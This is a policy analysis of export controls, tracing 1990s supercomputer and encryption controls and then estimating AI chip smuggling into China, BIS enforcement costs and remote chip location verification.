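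Officials were therefore setting the limit based on what companies planned to sell. Congress had also asked them to consider military uses. *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, examined whether they had. An earlier study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The administration's August 2000 report to Congress covered 22 of them and didn't assess how China's or Russia's ability to run any of them would affect American security.

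The other problem was clustering, linking ordinary computers through a network so that they work on one job. By May 1999 engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy without a licence. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had its own cluster. The 1995 study had barely considered clusters, though it warned that they deserved more attention. Its forecast that the floor would pass 16,000 MTOPS before 2000 was correct but far too cautious.

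GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective because it restricted single machines, while countries of concern could exceed the limit by combining unrestricted ones. It also found MTOPS invalid as a measure because the formula depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly data moved between memory and processors. The Commerce and Defense Departments broadly accepted these findings but refused to convene the expert panel GAO recommended. They said they were already studying the question but produced no evidence of this when GAO asked.

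GAO weakened its case by using MTOPS to show that clusters had overtaken the limit while arguing that MTOPS was a poor guide to what a computer could do. The measure was least reliable for clusters. Officials at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to run. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. A cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS was probably less useful than a single machine with the same rating, so the limits may have caused some inconvenience for a few years after they stopped blocking access to raw speed.

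By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many offices had machines that would have needed a licence to be exported to China in 1996. The government replaced MTOPS as its measure of computer performance in 2006.

### Visiting every machine

The 1996 rules let exporters decide whether a customer in tier 3 was civilian. Soon afterwards, a Russian nuclear weapons centre, Arzamas-16, obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules, and a Chinese military research institute in Changsha bought a Sun Microsystems machine through a distributor in Hong Kong. The Changsha computer went back to the United States in 1997, and the Russians moved the IBM computers to a commercial computing centre after two years of negotiation.

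Congress responded in November 1997 with a law requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 buyer. Other agencies had ten days to object. The law also required Commerce to visit every such computer after delivery, whether or not it had needed a licence.

Two agents typically spent two or three weeks in a country or group of countries. At each site they recorded the computer's serial number, asked who could use it remotely, and looked for signs of military ownership or suspiciously heavy security. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999) gives the results for the first year. Exporters shipped 390 computers, and Commerce completed visits to 104. It visited only one of the 191 in China. The Chinese authorities allowed no visits to machines shipped before an agreement of June 1998, or to later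 ones without a Chinese end-user certificate.

The next year Commerce more than doubled its visits, to over 240, including 46 in China. But exports rose to nearly 700 computers, according to *Increase in Computer Exports and Verifications* (1999), a press release from the Bureau of Export Administration, now called BIS. So the number of unvisited computers rose from 286 to roughly 450. By then several workstations costing less than $5,000 were fast enough to require a visit. Most visits were to places such as banks, insurers and telephone companies, and agents often returned to the same customer because the law required a visit for each computer, not each buyer.

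Congress had provided no money for any of this in the first year. The agency later asked for five more staff and about $1 million to screen notifications and make visits in fiscal year 2000. That is more than $1,400 for each of 700 machines, not counting the time of agents already moved from other work. Commerce complained that the visits were pulling agents away from investigations. GAO replied that the department could not name any other check it had failed to make as a result. The Office of Inspector General sided with Commerce and raised a more basic objection. An inspector could confirm that a computer was in the right building, but probably could not tell whether someone elsewhere was using it through a network. Rented computing creates the same problem today on a much larger scale.

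The visits did uncover the apparent sale of two computers to a military buyer, but checking orders before shipment seems to have accomplished more. Agencies objected to 101 of the 938 proposed sales that exporters reported between February 1998 and March 1999, and only 16 of those 101 later received a licence. Nine of the 101 involved customers who had previously bought such computers without any review. An objection only means that an official was suspicious, so these figures don't show how many diversions were prevented. Still, a desk review costs much less than a trip to Beijing and takes place before the computer ships.

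The visits were also hard to end. Commerce could raise the licence limits by itself, but it had to keep visiting machines above 2,000 MTOPS until Congress allowed that figure to rise too. In January 2002 it had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for computers that were no longer advanced enough to control. President Clinton had said a year earlier that he favoured ending controls on powerful computers and was keeping them because the law required it. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repeal. Most of the inspections weren't happening, but legislators had little to gain from voting to stop inspections in China.

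### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Keys are strings of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. During the Cold War the State Department licensed encryption exports as munitions, mainly so that American intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. In 1992 it agreed to approve mass-market software quickly if the keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys.

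A 40-bit key was already weak and became weaker as computers improved. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to find the 40-bit key protecting a message sent with Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student in California, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Faster computers, which made the MTOPS limits too strict for ordinary trade, also made encryption within the 40-bit limit useless to honest customers who wanted protection.

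The government first lost control of free encryption software. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a strong encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and gave it away in June 1991. Someone put it on the internet, and it was soon in use around the world. The authorities investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it would not have removed the copies already in circulation. The rules also restricted electronic files but not printed books, so in 1997 PGP's publishers exported the source code of a new version as books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

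Court rulings threatened the remaining encryption controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The appeals court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government changed its rules before the hearing. Bernstein therefore never won a final ruling, although the government had clearly been at risk of defeat.

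Foreign supply also put pressure on the controls. The mathematics of strong encryption had been public since the 1970s, and companies in Europe, Israel and elsewhere sold products based on it. A team at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries in 1999. Many were probably weak or obscure, but a foreign bank that wanted strong encryption could buy it without US government approval.

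This made the lost sales hard to justify. American companies could sell a strong version at home and a weak one abroad, as Netscape did, or sell weak encryption to everyone. Foreign customers knew when they were getting the weak version. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, examined these complaints in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report Congress had requested. The report acknowledged that export controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption. It recommended relaxing them gradually without abolishing them, starting by making products with 56-bit keys easy to export.

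The administration partly relaxed the controls. In November 1996 it moved responsibility for commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department and gave the Justice Department a role in reviewing licences. It also offered to let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys, a feature foreign customers were not asking for. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

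In January 2000 the US government dropped most of its export controls on encryption. Companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to seven countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism. Programmers could post source code online as long as they told the government where it was.

Copying alone probably didn't force this decision. PGP had been freely available abroad for more than eight years, yet large American companies kept obeying the key limits because they had business to lose. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, so the limits still affected millions of users long after determined people could get around them. Foreign competition and the prospect of lost sales mattered more for commercial products, while copying and the Bernstein case mattered more for published code. Many websites still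 supported the weak export-grade encryption in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick them into using it.

### Are AI chips like the computers of the 1990s?

In how easily governments can control them, leading AI chips look more like the supercomputers of the 1980s than the workstations of the 1990s. They come from very few plants, large clusters of them are hard to hide, and ordinary consumers don't buy them. Critics of chip controls often cite the MTOPS limits as proof that hardware controls can't last, but in 2000 offices around the world used fast desktop processors, and no government could have kept those from China without stopping the computer trade altogether.

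Some features of AI chips make them harder to control. They are small, Nvidia makes them in the millions, and many pass through server makers and resellers before they reach a user, as workstations did. New generations also arrive quickly. These features make smuggling easier but don't make the chips common, so the controls seem more likely to be partly evaded than to lose their purpose.

Clustering is the more serious parallel. Huawei already sells a system that links 384 of its own chips to make up for the weakness of each one. But anyone could order the parts for the clusters of the 1990s, while Huawei depends on a few advanced production lines for its chips, and Western controls on chipmaking equipment restrict those lines too. American rules have also changed since the MTOPS limits, which applied to each machine separately. The November 2026 rule counts the total computing power a customer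 rents.

The floor for AI chips, in Goodman and colleagues' terms, depends mostly on what China can make for itself. India's experience shows how a control can encourage a country to raise that floor. India's weather service bought a Cray supercomputer under safeguards that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Partly out of frustration with such conditions, Indian institutes built their own parallel computers with openly sold Western processors, and by 1992 one institute had a machine that could reach 1.5 billion calculations a second. China's chipmakers have a stronger motive and far more money, but they can't buy the essential parts as freely.

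Trained models have more in common with PGP than with any computer, at least once their developers publish them. Closed models resemble PGP less, because Zimmermann wanted people to have his program, while a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has its own reasons to guard the weights. Foreign programmers could also write strong encryption from published mathematics on an ordinary computer, whereas building a rival to a leading AI model still requires the chips.

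## How many restricted chips reach China, and what does policing them cost?

No government publishes a count of smuggled AI chips, so researchers estimate the total from court papers, trade records and journalists' reports of chips on sale. In the most detailed public attempt, Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is roughly a third of the computing power in China and 3% of the world's. The estimate covers only hardware inside China, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

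### Two counts of the same chips

A smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain outside China and then reach a user inside the country. Epoch AI calls these stages diversion and resale, and estimates the volume at each. Both estimates describe the same chips, so they should be roughly equal.

The diversion estimate starts from twelve cases that prosecutors or journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025. They involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Epoch's researchers lower this total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have arrived, then scale it up to account for undetected smuggling.

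A simplified calculation starts with the two largest cases. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers in the largest case reached China. In the second, about 50,000 chips are missing from the Singaporean company Megaspeed, and Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of them did. Taking the midpoint of both ranges reduces the list's total to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming that reports are about 80% accurate lowers it to about 150,000. If that is a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000. The published figure, a median of 530,000, comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats this kind of calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range.

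The resale estimate is based on the market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and vendors advertise. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. For that year Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 vendors each sold roughly 200 to 12,000 chips, and that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through such dealers. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, or 118,000 chips in total. Adding the chips that bypass dealers brings the total to 144,000. Over both years, the full resale simulation gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

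Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the interval, so the combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than the lower bound of either method alone (180,000 and 230,000). The published interval is probably too narrow, because this approach treats the two methods' errors as unrelated, even though both methods draw on the same press investigations and count five of the same small cases.

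### Why the detection rate matters so much

The weakest number in the diversion estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. The figure relies on research into tax evasion, where about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, where about 33% is. Epoch's researchers consider these better guides than drug smuggling because catching a repeat chip smuggler also exposes earlier shipments.

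In the simplified calculation, a detection rate of 10% would put the total at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A rate of 80% would put it at 190,000, which is less than the undiscounted total for the alleged cases. The study's main text gives a plausible range of 10–80%, but a note gives 10–60%. At 60%, the total would be about 255,000.

More prosecutions wouldn't necessarily show how many chips reach China, because a new indictment could mean either that smuggling is bigger than anyone thought or that investigators now catch more of it. Officials may also already know about schemes that no public list includes. In the Supermicro case, BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before prosecutors published their charges.

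### How independent are the other estimates?

Two other groups have produced lower estimates. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Their paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, is for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In October 2023, they had thought there was an even chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

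Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave quantities, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for individual cards averaged 400, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and several can advertise the same shipment.

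*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. It takes the CNAS figure for 2024, counts each chip as roughly one H100, and adds a simulated figure for 2025. The simulation's median for 2025 was 240,000 until news of the Supermicro indictment broke. The analyst then raised the lower limit on smuggling, which increased the median by 30%, to 312,000.

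| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, diversion only | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale only | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
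| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates share data, so the overlap between their ranges gives less support than independent estimates would. The ChinaTalk estimate builds on the CNAS one, and the resale half of Epoch's model takes its vendor counts and most of its sales volumes from CNAS. An error in the original vendor figures would skew all three estimates in the same direction. Much of the remaining difference arises because Epoch's researchers think a larger share of the smuggled chips were recent, powerful models.

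Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling without counting vendors or indictments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a finding from September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce this kind of gap, because smugglers have good reason to mislabel shipments leaving Malaysia and much less reason to mislabel them on arrival in China.

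If the missing $3.2 billion were all AI servers, it would represent about 140,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in Epoch's case lists. That is a fifth to a quarter of the central estimate, which is a plausible share for one country. But trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a free-trade zone without counting as exports, and many servers contain no restricted chips. The gap makes large-scale smuggling through Malaysia more likely, but we can't tell from it whether the total is nearer 300,000 or a million.

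### Large for China, small for the world

If smuggled chips are a third of China's stock, smuggling has increased that stock by about half over what China bought lawfully or made itself. The smuggled share would be about a fifth at the bottom of Epoch's interval and more than half at the top. ChinaTalk's estimate is lower. Its count for China includes about 460,000 H100-equivalents of lawful imports and 904,000 of domestic chips, so smuggled chips make up a quarter of the hardware in the country, or about a sixth of the total when rented computing is included.

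Smuggled chips account for a few percent of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's import data, about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting China's own chips. Smuggling on the estimated scale hasn't come close to closing that gap, but it matters a good deal to Chinese developers who would otherwise have had to use slower chips. Grunewald and Fist found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

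Counting chips may also overstate what the buyers gained. Many of the reported vendors sell a few dozen or a few hundred chips at a time, and training a leading model takes thousands in one place. ChinaTalk adds that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips, though Chinese engineers may be able to repair it themselves. Scattered chips still work well for running trained models.

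These totals stop at the end of 2025. Since then, BIS has broken up several large smuggling schemes and begun approving sales of the H200, which should reduce demand for smuggled chips. Epoch AI notes that smuggling grew between 2024 and 2025 partly because controls tightened, so it would be a mistake to assume the same growth in 2026.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

The largest case is against people at Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The Justice Department alleges that employees sent $2.5 billion in servers to a front company that was passing them on to China. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in the scheme. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million in servers reached China in April and May 2025. They also say the front company had nowhere to put so many machines and that brokers moved most of them to China.

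The specific allegation covers only about a fifth of the hardware, or roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents. The claim about "most" of the servers is less precise, but the lack of storage space is good circumstantial evidence for it. An indictment sets out what prosecutors intend to prove, and the defendants can contest it.

The central evidence in the Megaspeed case is a gap between the number of chips the company imported and the number Nvidia found. Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, with at least 136,000 chips, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000. They could be in China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia didn't inspect, so Epoch AI allows that none may have been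 smuggled.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to a timeline in LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed on 17 November 2026 that they had been investigating the company since 2024. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Bloomberg found $787m of later imports, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both claims may be true, because Megaspeed also bought from a server maker, so deliveries from others could have continued after Nvidia stopped its own sales.

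Another restricted system was discovered through a loan filing. In November 2026, a company called Shanghai Shuoyao pledged an Nvidia GB300 rack as security for 96 million yuan, about $14 million, and the lender's filing included the rack's serial number. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg looked up the number in a public warranty database and identified the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company. The rack holds 72 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which nobody may send to China without an American licence. A second firm had described another Blackwell server at the same Shanghai data centre when it borrowed 90 million yuan.

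Gigabyte later traced the rack to a Malaysian customer, which had received it as a sample in late 2025. Gigabyte said that it had obtained the necessary permits and that the buyer had signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The rack went to Shanghai even though the paperwork was apparently in order. The data centre has several links to Megaspeed and its former executive Alice Huang, but Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* notes that Bloomberg had no evidence of Megaspeed sending chips there.

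One rack is a tiny fraction of 660,000 H100-equivalents, but the discovery matters because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once said such racks were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. The borrower was also willing to give a lender the rack's serial number, which suggests that people holding restricted hardware in China don't feel much need to hide it.

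### What small documented cases can tell us

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched public records for individual transactions and did not estimate a total. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as one item in a much larger equipment contract. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips in one day in March 2025, a few weeks before the H20 restriction.

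These transactions total about $15 million, enough for about 500 chips at the roughly $30,000 each that the universities paid. This figure is misleading as a measure of smuggling because C4ADS counted only chips that a document named explicitly, so its search would miss a server declared as something else. The investigators say their figures almost certainly understate the true volume. The transactions do provide firm evidence about the buyers, most of which had ties to the government and the defence industry.

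In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport seized 30 AI servers, worth about $12.2 million, that the exporter had declared as electrical components. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June that involved 72 servers. The repeated attempts suggest that smugglers can lose an occasional shipment and keep operating.

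### Nvidia's account

Nvidia long said it had no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. After a closed session on 1 December 2026, a senior Democrat said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged some diversion of American AI chips to China, which he had previously denied. The lawmaker added that Huang had not specifically said the chips were Nvidia's, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

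Two days later, Huang went further and publicly accepted that smugglers were getting computers with restricted Nvidia chips into China, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold to anyone it expected to divert them.

That settles whether smuggling happens, but Nvidia could still reasonably dispute how much. Most of Epoch's estimate is an allowance for undetected shipments, and a seller may well consider 3% of the world's computing power a small amount. Nvidia can also check better than any outside researcher, because it knows what it sold and its inspectors have counted servers at customers' sites. The Rakyat Post reports that Malaysia's trade minister has asked the company to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks, because the authorities there need that information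 to monitor where the chips go.

### What BIS has to work with

BIS's enforcement budget was $122 million in fiscal year 2026. Epoch's central estimate implies that smugglers moved about $11 billion of hardware over two years, valued at the manufacturers' prices for the two largest cases. On that basis, the budget is about 2% of the yearly trade in smuggled chips, and it also has to fund enforcement of every other control BIS administers, including those on Russia.

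GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that funding for BIS grew by 104% between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, or 52% after inflation. Funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but 104 of the 182 added positions went to a new office that protects American communications and technology supply chains, a separate job from controlling exports.

| | 2013 | Latest in GAO's study | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All BIS positions | 403 | 585 (2024) | +45% |
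| Licensing and rule-writing positions | 217 | 218 (2024) | 0% |
| Enforcement positions | 171 | 247 (2024) | +44% |
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 (2023) | +53% |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 (2023) | +151% |
| Checks on foreign buyers and users | 1,033 | 1,509 (2023) | +46% |

The licensing staff handled about 114 applications per position in 2013 and about 174 a decade later. Better software may explain some of the increase, but officials probably now spend less time on each case. The number of enforcement checks per position was about six in both years, but checks in 2013 rarely involved equipment as easy to resell, or as sought after in China, as an AI server.

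Grunewald and Fist say that BIS's enforcement budget has fallen in real terms in recent years. This doesn't contradict the auditors' figures, which cover the whole bureau over a longer period. They also found that BIS had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly two Mandarin speakers on its staff in May 2024. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limit what BIS can investigate inside China. Most of the practical work therefore has to happen in transit countries, where the six officers cover places as far apart as India and Taiwan.

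The administration has asked Congress for much more. In testimony, the bureau's head requested $301 million for enforcement in fiscal year 2027, which would raise the number of positions from 299 to 669 and the number of officials posted overseas from 25 to 65 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He also requested $11.7 million and 38 positions for licensing. Congress decides how much of the money BIS gets.

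It is hard to tell whether 669 is the right number. GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. BIS made one in 2016 but stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal year 2017. It told GAO it had used a staffing model for an assessment in March 2024, but the material it provided did not include the model. GAO was examining earlier budget requests, so BIS may have done better work since. Officials said unpredictable funding discouraged them from planning beyond the next budget. That is understandable, but without a long-term plan, Congress has little basis for choosing between 300 extra staff and 600.

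The enforcement budget is only part of what chip controls cost, and lost sales can be larger. After BIS tightened the rules for Southeast Asia on 19 November 2026, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post. Even a short pause could easily cost Nvidia and its partners more in delayed revenue than BIS spends on enforcement in a year.

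### Would more agents pay for themselves?

The Commerce Department wanted almost $152 million for 290 enforcement agents and 23 support staff, or about $486,000 per position, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued to a House subcommittee that agents stop companies from breaking the rules and bring in far more in fines than they cost.

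On average figures, he seems to be right. The $324 million in penalties for 2025 equals about $1.1 million for each of the 299 enforcement positions funded in 2026, while each position costs about $408,000. Kessler said in July 2026 that administrative penalties for the year were already double those of 2025. If penalties stayed that high, 313 new employees would have to bring in only a modest share of them to cover their own cost.

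Penalties have little visible connection to the number of enforcement staff. In 2024 BIS imposed $16 million in penalties with 247 enforcement positions, or about $65,000 per position, which is less than an agent costs. Penalties then rose twentyfold in a year, while staffing rose by about a fifth between 2024 and 2026. The increase in penalties came mostly from BIS settling a few very large cases and taking a harsher approach to penalties. In another year without a large case, penalties could again fall short of what agents cost.

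The large fines also had little to do with smuggled AI chips. Two of the three settlements Kessler highlighted, with Applied Materials and Cadence, were over chipmaking equipment and design software. In the third, Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over micro-electronics and automotive software. The only AI chip case he mentioned was an indictment of three people for diverting servers through Southeast Asia, apparently the Supermicro case. A criminal prosecution may eventually produce fines or confiscated assets, but only if it succeeds.

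Grunewald and Fist make an argument similar to Lutnick's, but about chips. They calculate that the maximum legal penalty, twice the value of the goods, could have exceeded $200 million in each of several smuggling cases from 2024, more than BIS's annual budget at the time. The brokers in those cases were selling inside China, where BIS can't collect, so the figure is not an estimate of what the Treasury would receive.

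Lutnick spoke of revenue for the United States, not for BIS. Federal fines normally go to the Treasury unless a law directs them elsewhere, so even a very profitable enforcement unit would still depend on Congress for its salaries. This arrangement makes sense because an agency that lived on its fines would gain most from pursuing large, solvent companies with careful records. It would have little financial reason to pursue a broker with a rented office and a hundred servers, who may be the better target if the aim is to keep chips out of China.

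So the hardware that agents might stop is a better reason to hire them than revenue, even if some years produce plenty of revenue. The servers that Malaysia seized in October were worth about $407,000 each, so if an agent prevented two such deliveries a year, the hardware kept out of China would be worth more than the agent costs. That seems easy to achieve, and many new agents might do it. Kessler complains that his staff have more leads than they can follow, which suggests that new agents would have useful work to do.

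We can't tell from the existing figures how many deliveries one more agent would prevent. The total amount of smuggling is uncertain by a factor of five, so even a large fall might not be visible in the estimates. Stopping a shipment doesn't always keep the chips from the buyer, because another broker may fill the order a month later. BIS presumably works on its most promising leads first, so an additional agent would probably prevent fewer deliveries than the current average. But a new agent could prevent more than the average if current staff are too overloaded to pursue good cases.

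BIS could use the proposed overseas postings to find out. It could send officers to some transit hubs a year or two before others, then compare how unexplained trade gaps, failed inspections and resale prices changed in each. Smugglers would probably move some of their business to the places without officers, which would make the postings look more effective than they were, so the comparison would also have to cover neighbouring routes.

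## Can tracking chips after sale make enforcement cheaper?

Smugglers usually get their chips through a lawful sale, so even a careful check before shipment can miss them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls assume officials can verify who has a chip after it is sold, but give them no means to do so. Someone has to inspect the chip in person, and the result is out of date if the owner sells the chip a week later.

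BIS has few people to check chips abroad. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* reports a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chips also change hands several times, so export paperwork can lead officers to the wrong country. An officer following the paperwork for the Nvidia rack found in Shanghai would have gone to Malaysia.

If officials could check most chips from a distance, they could save their visits for the places where something looked wrong.

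### Inspectors, cameras and signatures

Much of the public research on checking chips comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Its researchers agree that visiting the data centre is the most reliable check. An inspector counts the servers, compares the total with the records and examines a few at random. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that such visits could start immediately, but only where inspectors can get in.

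Grunewald proposes that importers pay private auditors, accredited by BIS, to make the visits. He estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. That would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 per inspection and $2.50 per chip. BIS would need 6 to 14 staff to supervise the auditors. The cost per chip is low because AI chips sit together in large numbers, whereas officials in the 1990s had to visit workstations one by one.

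But smugglers don't choose chips at random. Grunewald's auditors reach 95% by visiting large sites more often, so a front company with forty servers in a rented room would probably be much less likely to be caught. Importers would also have a reason to hire the most lenient auditor, although BIS could penalise auditors who didn't carry out their approved plans.

In a remote video inspection, an auditor tells someone at the site where to point the camera. This is cheaper than a site visit because nobody has to travel, but Avellar (2026) warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the people being inspected can stage the scene or use AI to generate the footage.

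A signed statement from the company costs almost nothing but proves very little. The Malaysian buyer of the Shanghai rack, for example, had signed one. A false statement can help prosecutors later if the company still exists.

The remaining option is to ask the chip itself over a network and time the answer, which is called delay-based or "ping-based" location verification.

| Method | Cost | Reliability | What it misses |
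|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Grows with the number of sites | High on the day of the visit | Anything that happens between visits |
| Remote video | Lower than a visit | Moderate | Staged or artificial footage |
| Signed company statement | Close to zero | Depends on the signer's honesty | Buyers who lie or disappear |
| Delay-based check | Mostly the fixed cost of a server network | High when the reply is fast, low when it is slow | Chips in transit, in storage or offline |

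Avellar suggests combining them, with delay-based checks running all the time and a video call or visit when a result looks odd.

### How a reply time limits distance

A delay-based check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key, stored in a protected part of the hardware.
2. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number.
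3. The chip uses its key to produce an answer that no other chip could give, and sends it back.
4. The landmark checks the answer and measures how long it took to arrive.
5. The reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark. Officials compare this with the place where the chip is supposed to be.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

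maximum distance in kilometres = reply time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. It therefore can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least about 26 milliseconds.

A slow reply is much less informative. An answer after 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from a data centre in Malaysia with a poor connection. Internet traffic often takes long detours. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives an average reply time of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

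IAPS tested the idea on measured network delays between Japanese and Chinese cities. A signal from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka, one way, which puts the sender within 933 kilometres of Osaka, so it is unlikely to be in China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which puts the sender within 4,848 kilometres. The real distance is about 1,400 kilometres, but a regulator would still correctly conclude that it couldn't rule out China and should investigate.

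Some signals travel faster than they do in fibre, so a cautious regulator might assume they travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second. The Tokyo chip's limit would then grow to 1,400 kilometres, far enough to include Shanghai, so an honest owner would come under suspicion. IAPS expects this stricter rule to often reject chips that are where their owners say they are, perhaps more than half the time.

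Landmarks therefore have to be close to the chips, especially near restricted countries. A data centre 100 kilometres from the Chinese border would have to respond within about one millisecond. South America and Africa would each need only a few landmarks, while East Asia might need one for every major city.

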